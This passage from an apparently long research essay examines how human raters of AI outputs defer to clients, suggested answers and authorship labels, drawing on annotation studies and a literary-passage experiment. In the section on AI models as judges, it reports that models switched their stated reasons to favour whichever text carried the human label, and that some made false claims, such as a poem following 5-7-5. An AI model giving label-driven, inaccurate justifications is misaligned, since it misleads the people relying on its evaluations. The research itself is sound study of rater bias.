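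The scale's upper limit can also make harsher raters look more consistent. In an invented example, two people rate ten prompts and agree completely on their order. The lenient rater gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 to five prompts about child harm, and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 to five on other subjects. The strict rater adds 25 points to every score, but the scale stops at 100, so the child-harm scores become 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100. For this theme, the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.20 and the strict rater's is about 0.05, so the strict rater appears four times as consistent even though neither rated erratically.

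Real ratios are much closer to 1, and the example doesn't prove that the ceiling caused the correlation in PluriHarms. But some of its prompts had average ratings above 80, so many raters must have been near the top of the scale. Showing the same people the same prompts again would separate stability from harshness, because a lenient rater can repeat a 30 as easily as a strict one can repeat a 95. It would not separate either from deference, because someone who assumes that researchers studying harm want high scores might rate most of the worrying prompts near 100, get a low ratio and pass a filter meant to remove bad data.

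Ghafouri and colleagues then report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority, with 50 points as the dividing line. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed. When they drew only from the less consistent half, 11 changed. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but a developer would use only the first filter, which drops the less consistent raters.

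Some flips were likely anyway, since Li and colleagues had filled the dataset with borderline prompts and the consistent group was harsher. A flip also doesn't necessarily correct an error. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. The conference website lists their paper under a milder title, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. In the abstract there, they give no percentages and only ask whether developers are mistaking noise for signal.

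### Asking raters about themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of 97 PluriHarms raters predicted the inconsistency ratio, and none had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5% level. The characteristics included age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and three psychological factors. If they had predicted inconsistency, a developer could have screened raters with a questionnaire, which is cheaper than repeating questions. Li and colleagues had found that demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves.

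This is a reason to screen people by what they do rather than who they are, although the evidence is not conclusive because of the problems with the ratio described above. The same analysis suggests testing raters on the kind of material they will work with. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation in the ratio as differences between people, so someone who looks steady on one subject may not be on another.

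For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, until each rater has 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. A rater who gives the same answer on 12 of 16 repeats has a consistency of 75%, with a standard error of 11 points. This is precise enough to catch someone who clicks at random, but not to rank competent raters.

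Chen and colleagues tested another kind of self-report. Before their conversations, PRISM participants had said how important it was to them that an AI's answers be, for example, factual, creative or safe. Chen and colleagues compared these stated priorities with the scores the same people gave to different answers to the same prompt. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the strongest association with the score, though the survey hadn't asked about it. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation scored 5.6 points higher on average. The survey also hadn't asked about lists and headings, which added 1.9 points to the score, or about refusals or phrases such as "as an AI", which lowered it by 2.1.

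People who said a quality mattered more to them didn't detectably give more weight to the text feature that stood in for it. Some of the stand-ins were crude, however. For factual content, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, and this count was barely related to how factual participants found an answer. When they instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about a quality tended to give higher scores to models that others considered strong on it. So participants' stated priorities had some connection with their choices, but didn't predict how much a person would reward length.

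Specific complaints were more informative, as participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But none of this helped much to predict an individual's choices. A general model with no information about the rater ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement, and the most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points. The study is a working paper about short answers from 2023 models, and its associations don't prove that length itself caused the higher scores.

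Length is a property of the text, so rewarding it isn't deference to status. But if a candidate sincerely says "I judge answers on accuracy", that is weak evidence of what they will reward, and there is little reason to expect "I ignore famous names" to be better evidence.

### Why a consistent rater may still be deferring

A rater who always picks the answer marked "expert" passes all four diagnostics, so the ratings would count as genuine preferences. The rater passes the temporal diagnostic because the label is still there when the question is repeated. Rewording the tenant's question doesn't affect the label, and reversing the order of the answers doesn't separate the label from its answer. Across many questions about tenancy, the rater's choices will be as coherent as the experts' views.

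A repeat test can favour a rater who defers to status labels. Suppose Answer B is half a point better than Answer A. A rater who ignores labels picks A 38% of the time, so the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.38² + 0.62², or about 53%. For a very deferential rater, the word "expert" on A adds four points to its score. This rater picks A 97% of the time and gives the same answer twice about 94% of the time. The rater who ignores labels is less consistent because the two answers are nearly equal, so a company that kept only its most consistent raters would dismiss that rater and keep the deferential one.

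Moving the label to B between the two showings reverses the result. The rater who ignores the label still gives the same answer 53% of the time, while the deferential rater does so only 4% of the time. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Li and colleagues moved a status label like this, so the repeated questions in PRISM and PluriHarms can't distinguish between the two raters.

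## Paid annotators who follow the client or a suggested answer

Paid annotators have a client to satisfy, and in some jobs they also see a suggested answer to confirm. Either can lead to deference without a famous name or an "expert" label. Researchers have studied client influence through fieldwork and interviews, which can reveal annotators' motives but not how often those motives change a label. They have studied suggested answers through experiments, which can measure how often a suggestion changes a label.

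### Guessing what the client wants

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for other firms' AI systems. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them mostly by the picture. The 24 interviews also included managers at other annotation companies and staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images. The projects involved photographs and video rather than AI outputs, so the findings apply to raters of AI outputs only insofar as those raters have a similar relationship with their clients.

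In one project, a large corporation sent the Buenos Aires company video from a petrol station and asked it to count and classify the vehicles, without specifying the categories. The corporation had given the same job to competing companies and planned to hire the best. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several people worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, the team's quality analyst.

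That is deference by the definition used here, because the team might have categorized the same footage differently for another client. It was also reasonable, since no fact about the vehicles determines whether an SUV counts as a car, and the client was going to use the numbers.

Most projects came with instructions. When these left a case unclear, a Buenos Aires annotator asked a reviewer, who could ask the team leader, then the quality department and finally the client's contact person. At both companies, people settled doubts by asking superiors more than by discussing them with other annotators. Eva, who founded the Sofia company, said it usually obeyed the client because the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense. When the researchers asked what "quality" meant, managers and workers said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects. Under that standard,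 as under OpenAI's agreement cutoffs, an annotator who guesses the client's view does as well as one who shares it.

Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, recalled a project in which she was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she had been wrong. The client may have known something about the product that made its interpretation better, or she may have just accepted that the client decides.

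The interviews are harder to interpret when annotators reported no conflict. In Sofia, a team sorted faces by sex, age group and seven ethnic categories that the client had chosen. The researcher on site thought these judgements were difficult, but the annotators called them easy, and Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him about them. Miceli and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people can come to see categories imposed by an authority as natural. That may have happened here. But Eva had also proposed the interviewees, and several of them spoke limited English, so some may have had little wish or ability to criticise the work.

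Nati's remark reveals a motive that no agreement rate could have shown, but it doesn't show how many labels the guessing changed. The two companies also can't represent the industry, because the researchers chose workplaces with clear hierarchies, where they expected they could trace decisions. To measure the effect, a company could give the same footage to two randomly chosen teams and tell each team that a different client had ordered it.

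### Compliance and the threat of lost pay

Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Consensus Trap* that workers in precarious jobs "prioritize requester compliance over honest subjectivity" to avoid economic penalties. A requester is a client on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay.

Their study is a literature review. They collected 30,897 records of papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven academic conferences, narrowed them to 346 papers using keywords and reading, and grouped the findings into themes. They didn't interview or test any workers themselves. For the claim about compliance, they cite earlier studies in which annotators reported that clients disapproved of subjective answers and that departing from instructions could cost them their payment or bring platform-wide penalties.

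These reports make the motive believable, and an example shows how strong it could be. Suppose an annotator is 80% sure that a comment is harmless but thinks there is a 70% chance that the client will call it offensive. The client pays 10 cents for each label it accepts and nothing for the others. Marking the comment "harmless" earns 3 cents on average, while marking it "offensive" earns 7. The annotator's own confidence matters to this calculation only as a clue to what the client thinks. If the client paid 10 cents either way, the annotator would lose no money by answering honestly.

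Munir and colleagues overstate their case when they describe consensus in general as manufactured by clients who refuse to pay for dissent. Five annotators may all label an image "bus" because it shows a bus. To attribute agreement to penalties, researchers would need to compare labels for the same items with and without the risk of losing pay. Their review does not report how often workers suppress their own views.

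### Planting wrong suggestions

Munir and colleagues also criticise the growing use of people to check labels proposed by an AI model, because the proposed label can sway their judgement towards it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of work in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 annotators in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific.

Each annotator saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table suggested a number, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers emissions along a company's value chain, other than its direct emissions and those from the electricity it buys. The annotator marked the number as correct or incorrect. Experts had already established the right answers. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made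 on similar tables.

The researchers randomly varied three things, which produced eight groups:

- Half the annotators had to type the right number whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and on these everybody saw the same four wrong and three right suggestions. Beck and colleagues used two error rates:

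undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / wrong suggestions shown

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / right suggestions shown

An annotator who accepted one of the four wrong suggestions therefore had an undercorrection rate of 25%.

Overall, annotators handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly, but their success depended heavily on the kind of suggestion.

| The suggested number | Was it right? | Annotators who judged it correctly |
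|---|---|---|
| Contained a slip, such as two confused digits | No | 82% |
| Came from the wrong year or scope in the table | No | About 77% |
| Broke one of the definitions in the instructions | No | 31% |
| Gave BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions, which required specialist knowledge to check | Yes | 21% |

If the four scored errors were one slip, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken definition, annotators caught about 67% of them on average, which would make the undercorrection rate about 33%.

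Not all of that is deference. The annotators who accepted a number that broke a definition may not have understood the rule, although it was on the screen. On the BlackBerry table, 79% rejected a right answer that they believed came from an AI, so most weren't accepting whatever it suggested. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working without suggestions, so nobody can calculate how many of the accepted errors people would have made on their own. Every suggestion also had the same supposed source, so the experiment can't show whether the words "according to the AI" mattered or whether any number in that position would have had the same effect.

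### Effort, first impressions and the bonus

Annotators who had to type a replacement rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Planted errors also catch annotators who accept a suggested number to avoid typing and aren't necessarily impressed by AI.

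The first three suggestions did not meaningfully change what annotators did later. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or examined each table on its own. Some may also have missed the early errors, which would have given them no reason to lose trust.

The bonus did not meaningfully change accuracy or either error rate. It was small, since an annotator with a one in ten chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that annotators may already have been doing their best on a difficult task. A larger or more attainable bonus might have a different effect.

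### Who accepted the wrong suggestions

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), gives the full regression results from an earlier analysis of the experiment. Annotators at or above the median for favourable attitudes had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong suggestion than those below it. At those odds, someone who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions would accept about 37%.

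In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's figures don't support that ranking. On the regression's scale, the difference in undercorrection between Black and Asian American annotators was more than twice as large as the difference associated with attitudes, and the difference between the fastest quarter of annotators and the others was also larger. The later analysis divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, so its most sceptical and most favourable groups may be further apart. None of these comparisons establishes a cause, because the researchers didn't assign attitudes, ethnicity or speed at random.

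Sceptics also had an advantage because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. Rejecting every suggestion would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting every one 43%. If a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 35% of right ones, the dissertation's coefficients imply that a similar person with favourable attitudes would accept about 37% of the wrong ones and reject about 32% of the right ones. The sceptic would then be about 3 percentage points more accurate when four in seven suggestions are wrong. If only one in ten were wrong and both people behaved the same way, the sceptic would be about 1.6 points less accurate. A company whose AI is usually right could therefore lose accuracy by hiring only sceptics.

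### Using planted errors to screen a rater

A screener can test whether a rater defers to suggested answers by adding wrong suggestions to golden questions, which have known correct answers. A rater who follows a wrong suggestion fails the question. The screener can then calculate each rater's undercorrection rate, the share of wrong suggestions the rater accepts. The screener also needs the overcorrection rate, the share of correct suggestions the rater rejects, because a rater who rejects every suggestion has an undercorrection rate of zero.

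Four planted errors per rater are enough to compare large groups but too few to judge one person. If a rater's true undercorrection rate is 33%, the standard error with four errors is about 24 percentage points. A screener would have to spread many more planted errors through the work and remove them from the final dataset. If the planted errors become too obvious, raters may start rejecting suggestions because they expect a trap.

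The screener should also include equally difficult items without a suggestion, because the undercorrection rate alone doesn't show whether suggestions cause a rater's errors. Suppose two raters each choose the wrong answer on 45% of the items with a planted error. Without suggestions, the first is wrong 20% of the time and the second 45%. Suggestions add 25 points to the first rater's error rate and nothing to the second's, so the first needs protection from suggestions and the second needs training or easier work.

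Planted errors don't work when several answers are reasonable, such as when a rater chooses between two decent replies to the tenant with the worn carpet. The screener can instead randomly choose which answer to mark as suggested, as in a test with swapped labels.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, comparing three forms of AI assistance with control conditions. Suggestions from language models made annotators more confident but not faster. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that a rater reached a judgement independently. The researchers also warn that reviewing suggestions can change the mix of labels and distort evaluations of the model. For example, if annotators adopt a model's suggestions and a developer then uses their labels to grade the same model, its score will be inflated by agreement that its suggestions helped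 produce.

### What could reduce the deference

A rater who judges an item before seeing any suggestion can't be following that suggestion. If the rater then sees a planted wrong answer and is allowed to change their own, the screener can count how often they abandon a right answer for the wrong one. Beck and colleagues didn't test this procedure, so their experiment can't show whether it would improve the final labels. The procedure would take longer than checking a ready-made answer, although Schroeder and colleagues' finding on speed suggests that ready-made answers save little time, at least in some tasks.

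Clients could also stop penalising disagreement on ambiguous items, and still refuse to pay for careless work by using golden questions with clear answers. This follows from Munir and colleagues' account of lost pay, but they don't compare workers who face penalties with workers who don't. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Bias in the Loop*, where annotators disagreed less when disagreeing required a little extra typing. But those who didn't have to type also rejected more right answers, so making disagreement easier isn't automatically better. Beck and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, asking one group to judge the suggestions and another to supply corrections. A simpler option might be to have everyone type the number they find in the table, whether or not it matches the suggestion.

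The evidence for asking raters to write down their reasons is weaker. Munir and colleagues mention methods that use written explanations to distinguish real agreement from careless answers, but carelessness is a different problem from deference. A rater who picks Answer A because of its "expert" label can still write a sensible sentence about the statute it cites. Requiring reasons only for disagreement could even increase deference, since it adds work to one of the two choices, as the typing requirement did. If a client wants reasons, it should ask for them whether the rater accepts or rejects the suggestion.

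Miceli and colleagues want clients and annotation companies to keep a written record instead, stating whose product the labels serve, who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided that a label was correct. Annotators might still guess what the client wants, but people who use the petrol station data could at least find out who decided that an SUV was a car. The researchers didn't test this, and they expect companies to resist because record-keeping takes time and could reveal trade secrets.

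## Literary passages with true, false and no author labels

In the experiment with greenhouse gas tables, Beck and colleagues attributed every suggested number to an AI, so they couldn't tell how much the source mattered. Measuring that requires showing people the same text under different names. Haverals and Martin did so in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (first posted October 2025, revised September 2026), using short literary passages, half by a well-known French author and half by OpenAI's GPT-4. Like many raters of AI outputs, their participants read two texts and picked one, though the texts weren't chatbot answers.

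### One bus ride in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, a dream and a string of insults. A young man with a long neck quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Queneau's plain opening version and a short instruction, such as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version." They removed phrases like "Here is the rewritten version" but otherwise left GPT-4's text unchanged.

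The researchers recruited 580 people through Prolific and kept 556. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks. Each person read a description of a style and two passages, then chose the passage that captured the style better. Everyone did this for five styles, which produced 2,780 choices. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In two of them, one passage was labeled "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated (GPT-4)".

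| Condition | Label on GPT-4's passage | Label on Queneau's passage | People's choices that went to GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | None | 55.3% |
| True labels | GPT-4 | Queneau | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | Queneau | GPT-4 | 61.5% |

Nobody took part in more than one condition, and in the blind condition the screens and instructions didn't mention AI at all.

### From three percentages to one label effect

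Without names, people slightly favoured GPT-4's passages, choosing them 55.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.1% to 58.5%), so the preference probably isn't due to chance. But this finding is about 30 pairs of texts, and it would be the same whether labels had a huge effect or none. If names didn't matter, both labelled groups would also have chosen GPT-4's passages about 55% of the time. If everybody always followed Queneau's name, they would have chosen GPT-4's passages 0% of the time with true labels and 100% with swapped ones.

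A more recent quiz in the *New York Times* has the same limitation. Readers compared five excerpts by famous authors with versions by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to the essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an average of about 49% preferred the human excerpt, with a range from 35% for a passage by Carl Sagan to 56% for one from Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*. The results can't show how many readers would have switched if they had seen Sagan's name. The blinding was also imperfect, because some people can recognise AI prose. One commenter picked the human excerpt all five times without knowing several of the writers.

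The share choosing GPT-4's passage was 55.3 − 47.8 = 7.5 percentage points lower in the group that saw true labels than in the blind group, which gives a first estimate of the label's influence. The names may not explain the whole difference, because only the labelled group knew that AI had written one of the passages, and this may have changed how they read both. The labelled group also decided faster, in 92 seconds on average compared with 116 in the blind group.

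The two labelled groups make a better comparison. Both saw the same texts and the same two names, and only the pairing differed:

label effect = 61.5% − 47.8% = 13.7 percentage points

If all the choices were independent, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. They weren't fully independent, because each person made five, but Haverals and Martin also found a clear effect when they analysed the results by person.

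Compared with the blind group, true labels lowered the result for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2, which together make up the 13.7 points. The two shifts nearly cancel out, so the average of the labelled groups is 54.7%, close to the blind result.

### A few followers or many small shifts

The label effect doesn't show how many people deferred. Suppose 13.7% of people always choose the passage with Queneau's name, and everybody else ignores names and chooses GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. With true labels, GPT-4's passage gets 0.863 × 55.3%, or 47.7% of the choices. With swapped labels, it also gets the 13.7% who always choose Queneau's name, for a total of 61.4%. Both figures are within 0.1 percentage points of the observed ones.

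The Bradley-Terry model fits nearly as well on the opposite assumption, that everybody is slightly deferential. If GPT-4's passages are 0.19 points better on average and Queneau's name adds 0.28 points for every reader, the formula predicts that readers will choose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time with true labels, 61.5% with swapped labels and 54.7% with none. A bonus of 0.28 would rarely change a choice between two texts of very different quality, whereas the unconditional followers in the first scenario would choose Queneau's name however bad the text was. A company would want to dismiss those followers, but dismissing raters would make little sense if everybody had a slight bias. Five choices under one arrangement of labels are far too few to tell whether someone is an unconditional follower or only slightly biased.

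The 13.7 points are also a net figure. Some readers may have avoided the passage labelled "Queneau", perhaps because they suspected a trap or disliked experimental literature, and each of them would offset one reader who followed the label.

Chance may explain most of the variation between styles. The effect favoured Queneau's name in 25 of the 30 styles and ranged from 33 points for a version about the sense of touch to −21 points for the lipogram, a version without the letter "e". Only about 30 people judged each style in each condition, so even if the true effect were the same for every style, chance would give the 30 results a standard deviation of nearly 12 points. The actual standard deviation is about 13 points.

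### How AI models changed their reasons

Haverals and Martin ran the same test on 13 AI models, three times each. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time in the blind condition, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. That is a label effect of 34.3 points, two and a half times the effect on people. Every model favoured the human label more strongly than people did on average. The researchers ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so newer models may react differently.

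In a second experiment, 14 models wrote their own versions of the 30 styles and judged one another's versions against Queneau's. The label effect was 25.8 points. An earlier test doesn't affect a model's judgement unless it is included in the prompt, so the researchers could show the same model the same two passages under both arrangements of labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the 5,846 resulting pairs of judgements. Combined with the net label effect, this means that the model favoured whichever passage had the human label in about 29% of pairs and whichever didn't in about 3%.

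Unlike the people, the models also had to explain their choices. In the science fiction version, Queneau invents words such as "astrohelicoptering" and "vrxtz". Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, praised these words as part of a tradition of building new worlds when the labels were true, but called them "excessive" and said they distracted from the story when the labels were swapped.

To find out how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three AI models classify the arguments without seeing the labels. Two researchers had first tried out the categories on 98 pairs of explanations. They agreed well on which passage an argument favoured, but less well on whether a vague remark belonged in a category such as "naturalness". The most reliable results are therefore those for vocabulary, formal rules and clarity:

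- When a model discussed vocabulary in both explanations, the argument switched to favour the other passage 31.4% of the time.
- Arguments about formal rules, such as metre or a forbidden letter, switched 30.1% of the time.
- Arguments about clarity switched only 9.0% of the time, perhaps because Queneau's versions are often hard to follow whatever name they carry.

Across all six categories that the researchers used, between 85% and 97% of the switches favoured the passage with the human label.

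Sometimes a model also used a new argument when the labels changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, compared Queneau's haiku with one by another AI model. With true labels, it preferred Queneau's for its sparse imagery and didn't mention syllables. With swapped labels, it preferred the other poem because it supposedly followed the 5-7-5 pattern more closely. That poem had four lines and didn't follow the pattern, while Queneau's did.

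Haverals and Martin point out that the models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal how the models chose. The explanations are still a useful warning to screeners, because anyone who read only one of Claude's would have found a specific argument about the text and no sign that the label mattered. The experiment can't show whether people would have justified their choices the same way.

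### A famous name or a human one

The label "Original Queneau (transl. Wright)" identifies the passage as written by a human. It also suggests that the author is established enough to be translated, and perhaps that the other passage is an imitation. A reader swayed by this label may have been responding to Queneau's prestige or to the claim that a human rather than a machine wrote the passage.

Haverals and Martin tried to separate the two with different labels, but they tested these only on AI models.

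| Labels | GPT-4's passage chosen, true labels | GPT-4's passage chosen, swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau and GPT-4 | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI" | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |

They describe the three effects as comparable and conclude that the models respond to the category, human or AI, and not to status or wording. The category clearly matters, since the models favoured an unnamed human even over an AI with an award. But the neutral labels had an effect about a third smaller than the original ones. Something else in the original wording seems to have added around 11 points, possibly Queneau's name, the mention of a translator, or the contrast between "written" and "generated". Prestige may therefore have contributed to the original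 result without being the main cause.

The results for people don't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of category. The closest test is an analysis of the 382 participants who had never heard of *Exercises in Style*. Their label effect was 13.4 points, almost the same as for all participants, so admiration for this particular book can't explain much of it. But even someone who has never heard of Queneau can infer from the translation credit that he is a published author. Prestige might account for a third of the effect on AI models, but they reacted to the labels much more strongly than people did, so it isn't safe to assume the same share for people.

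Two further tests on people would separate the effect of an author's prestige from the effect of a human or AI label. The first would attribute both passages to humans, one famous and one unknown, so that only prestige differed. Sherif's experiments in the 1930s were closer to this test, since every passage carried an author's name. The second would label the passages only "human" and "AI".

### Anonymous fragments of Dutch novels

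Famous names might also influence how people rate human authors. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020) provide evidence on this in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*. They started from an earlier survey in which about 14,000 readers of Dutch-language books rated novels they had read on a scale from 1 ("Definitely not literary") to 7 ("Highly literary"). The survey identified each novel by author and title. According to their poster, the novels in the new study had about 400 ratings each.

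For the new study, 48 people rated fragments of eight of those novels on the same scale. The researchers chose four novels that the survey had rated as highly literary and four from the middle of the scale. Each 250-word fragment came from the start of a chapter. The researchers removed the author and title and reduced the main characters' names to initials.

| Author | Genre | Average rating of the anonymous fragment | Place among the eight, anonymous | Place among the eight, survey |
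|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortier | Literary | 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Durlacher | Literary | 4.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Dijkzeul | Suspense | 4.7 | 3 | 7 |
| Den Tex | Suspense | 4.6 | 4 | 6 |
| Smit | Literary | 4.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Van der Heijden | Literary | 4.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Dorrestein | Literary | 4.0 | 7 | 4 |
| Appel | Suspense | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |

The top and bottom places stayed the same, but two suspense novels rose and two literary novels fell. Reputation could have caused this by raising the literary authors' ratings in the survey and lowering those of the suspense authors, but other explanations fit too. The survey's readers were judging whole novels from memory, and a reviewer had called the plot of Dijkzeul's book predictable, which a reader of 250 words couldn't have noticed. The choice of fragment also matters. Dorrestein's contained the line "I am Mrs Pacman", which led one reader to give it 6 out of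 7 and another to give it 1, so a different page might have changed her place in the ranking.

With 48 ratings per fragment, the averages have standard errors of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to separate Mortier from Appel but not Dijkzeul from Van der Heijden. Having only eight novels, with one fragment each, is a bigger weakness than the small number of readers. The rank correlation between the two orderings in the table is somewhat under 0.5, and with eight items it would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The readers also came from the researchers' social network, so they may not resemble the survey's readers.

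The study therefore gives some evidence that readers with and without names respond to the same things in a text. Most of the 48 readers ranked the fragments in an order that correlated at more than 0.4 with the survey. But the study can't measure how much the names added, because the two groups also differed in who they were and how much they had read. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen acknowledge this and propose showing one group the fragments with authors' names and another the same fragments without names. That design would still rely on short excerpts, and several people who commented on the *New York Times* quiz complained that isolated quotations put the human authors at a disadvantage, because they had written them as parts of longer works.

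The study also illustrates a risk in training models on ratings given with names visible. In earlier work, a statistical model given only the text of the novels explained about 61% of the variation in their survey ratings. For six of the eight novels in the new study, models of this kind came closer to the survey's ratings than the 48 readers did. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen warn that the models may have learned to recognise genre and the author's gender, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the survey's readers paid little attention to reputation. Some survey readers had justified a low rating by saying only that a book was a suspense novel, and literary novels by women scored half a point lower on average than those by men. If certain words are common in suspense novels, a model can learn to give lower ratings to books that use them, even without a name or genre label.

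### When readers care who wrote it

Calling the 13.7-point effect deference assumes that authorship shouldn't affect the choice, and many readers would disagree. Someone who treasures a letter from their grandmother wouldn't exchange it for an identical text by GPT-4, for reasons unrelated to her status. A reader may likewise want a poem about grief to come from someone who has grieved. Haverals and Martin cite earlier research in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they were attributed to a poet rather than a computer program.

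Such a preference can be stable and consistent with a person's other attitudes, so it could meet Ghafouri and colleagues' criteria for a genuine preference. It fails the narrower definition used here because it changes with the label. The objection is that this definition is too narrow, because authorship is part of what some readers are choosing, and they simply learn it from the label. The choice rates can't distinguish these readers from people who follow a prestigious name.

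One reply is that the label effect is an error whatever the reader values. Haverals and Martin asked which passage captured a style better, not which one people would rather own or read, and the author's identity shouldn't affect that judgment. A reader who cares deeply about human authorship can still admit that GPT-4 wrote the better sonnet.

The reply works best when a style has a rule that anyone can check. GPT-4's lipogram contains the forbidden "e" nine times, in words such as "crowded" and "side", regardless of who is named as its author. Yet the AI models chose it 28.9% of the time when it was labeled as GPT-4's and 63.9% when it was labeled as Queneau's. One model claimed that the passage successfully avoided the letter. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped (6 of 33) than when they were true (12 of 31). Haverals and Martin take this as a sign that people kept applying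 the rule. But the drop is less than two standard errors, and nearly half the people in the blind condition had chosen the passage that broke the rule.

For other styles, the reply is weaker. Haverals and Martin asked the AI models which version "more authentically embodies" the style, and they say these instructions mirrored the ones for people. Someone could reasonably think that a human's imitation of Cockney speech is more authentic than a machine's. Authorship can also affect what a text means. A reader may take "vrxtz" as a joke about science fiction under Queneau's name, but as a malfunction under GPT-4's. If the passage is a parody in one case and a mistake in the other, how well it fits the style may really depend on who wrote it.

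Some people may also have answered a different question from the one on the screen. A reader who finds two passages equally good still has to choose one, and might use the choice to support human writers. That would be a sincere preference but not a judgement about style. Also, the question in most rating tasks is simply which answer is better or which one the rater prefers. That wording allows raters to consider authorship, so the reply doesn't apply to those tasks.

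Researchers could separate the two kinds of judgement by asking readers which passage in each pair fits the style better and which one they would rather have in a book. If the label changed only the second answer, that would suggest that readers care about authorship but can set it aside when judging style. If it changed both answers, at least some readers would probably be judging style by the name rather than the text, especially for styles with clear rules.

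A developer training a reward model would have reason to hide the names even if every reader in the experiment sincerely valued human authorship. A language model trained on the readers' choices could learn to imitate the human authors' words, but its output still wouldn't be written by a human.

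## Human and AI labels on answers and health information

Few people read a news summary because they care who wrote it. If a label still changes how they judge it, the argument that readers value human authorship for its own sake is weaker than it is for literature. Three experiments tested "human" and "AI" labels on ordinary text: paragraphs and summaries, answers to popular questions, and health information. In all three, readers judged text more favourably when it was labelled as human, but the size of the effect varied widely.

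### Rephrased paragraphs, summaries and arguments

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare a human's text with an AI model's. There were three tasks:

- Choose the more readable of two paragraphs, one from the start of a Wikipedia article and one that an AI model had rephrased.
- Choose the summary that gives the most relevant information from a news article in a clear manner.
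- Choose the paragraph that better supports a claim, such as that social media companies should verify users' identities.

Each task used 200 human texts. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model each generated an alternative to every text, making 600 pairs per task. Three workers judged each pair without labels, three with true labels and three with swapped labels, for a total of 16,200 judgements across all tasks. No worker took part in more than one condition of the same task.

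| Task | Human's text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Arguments | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |

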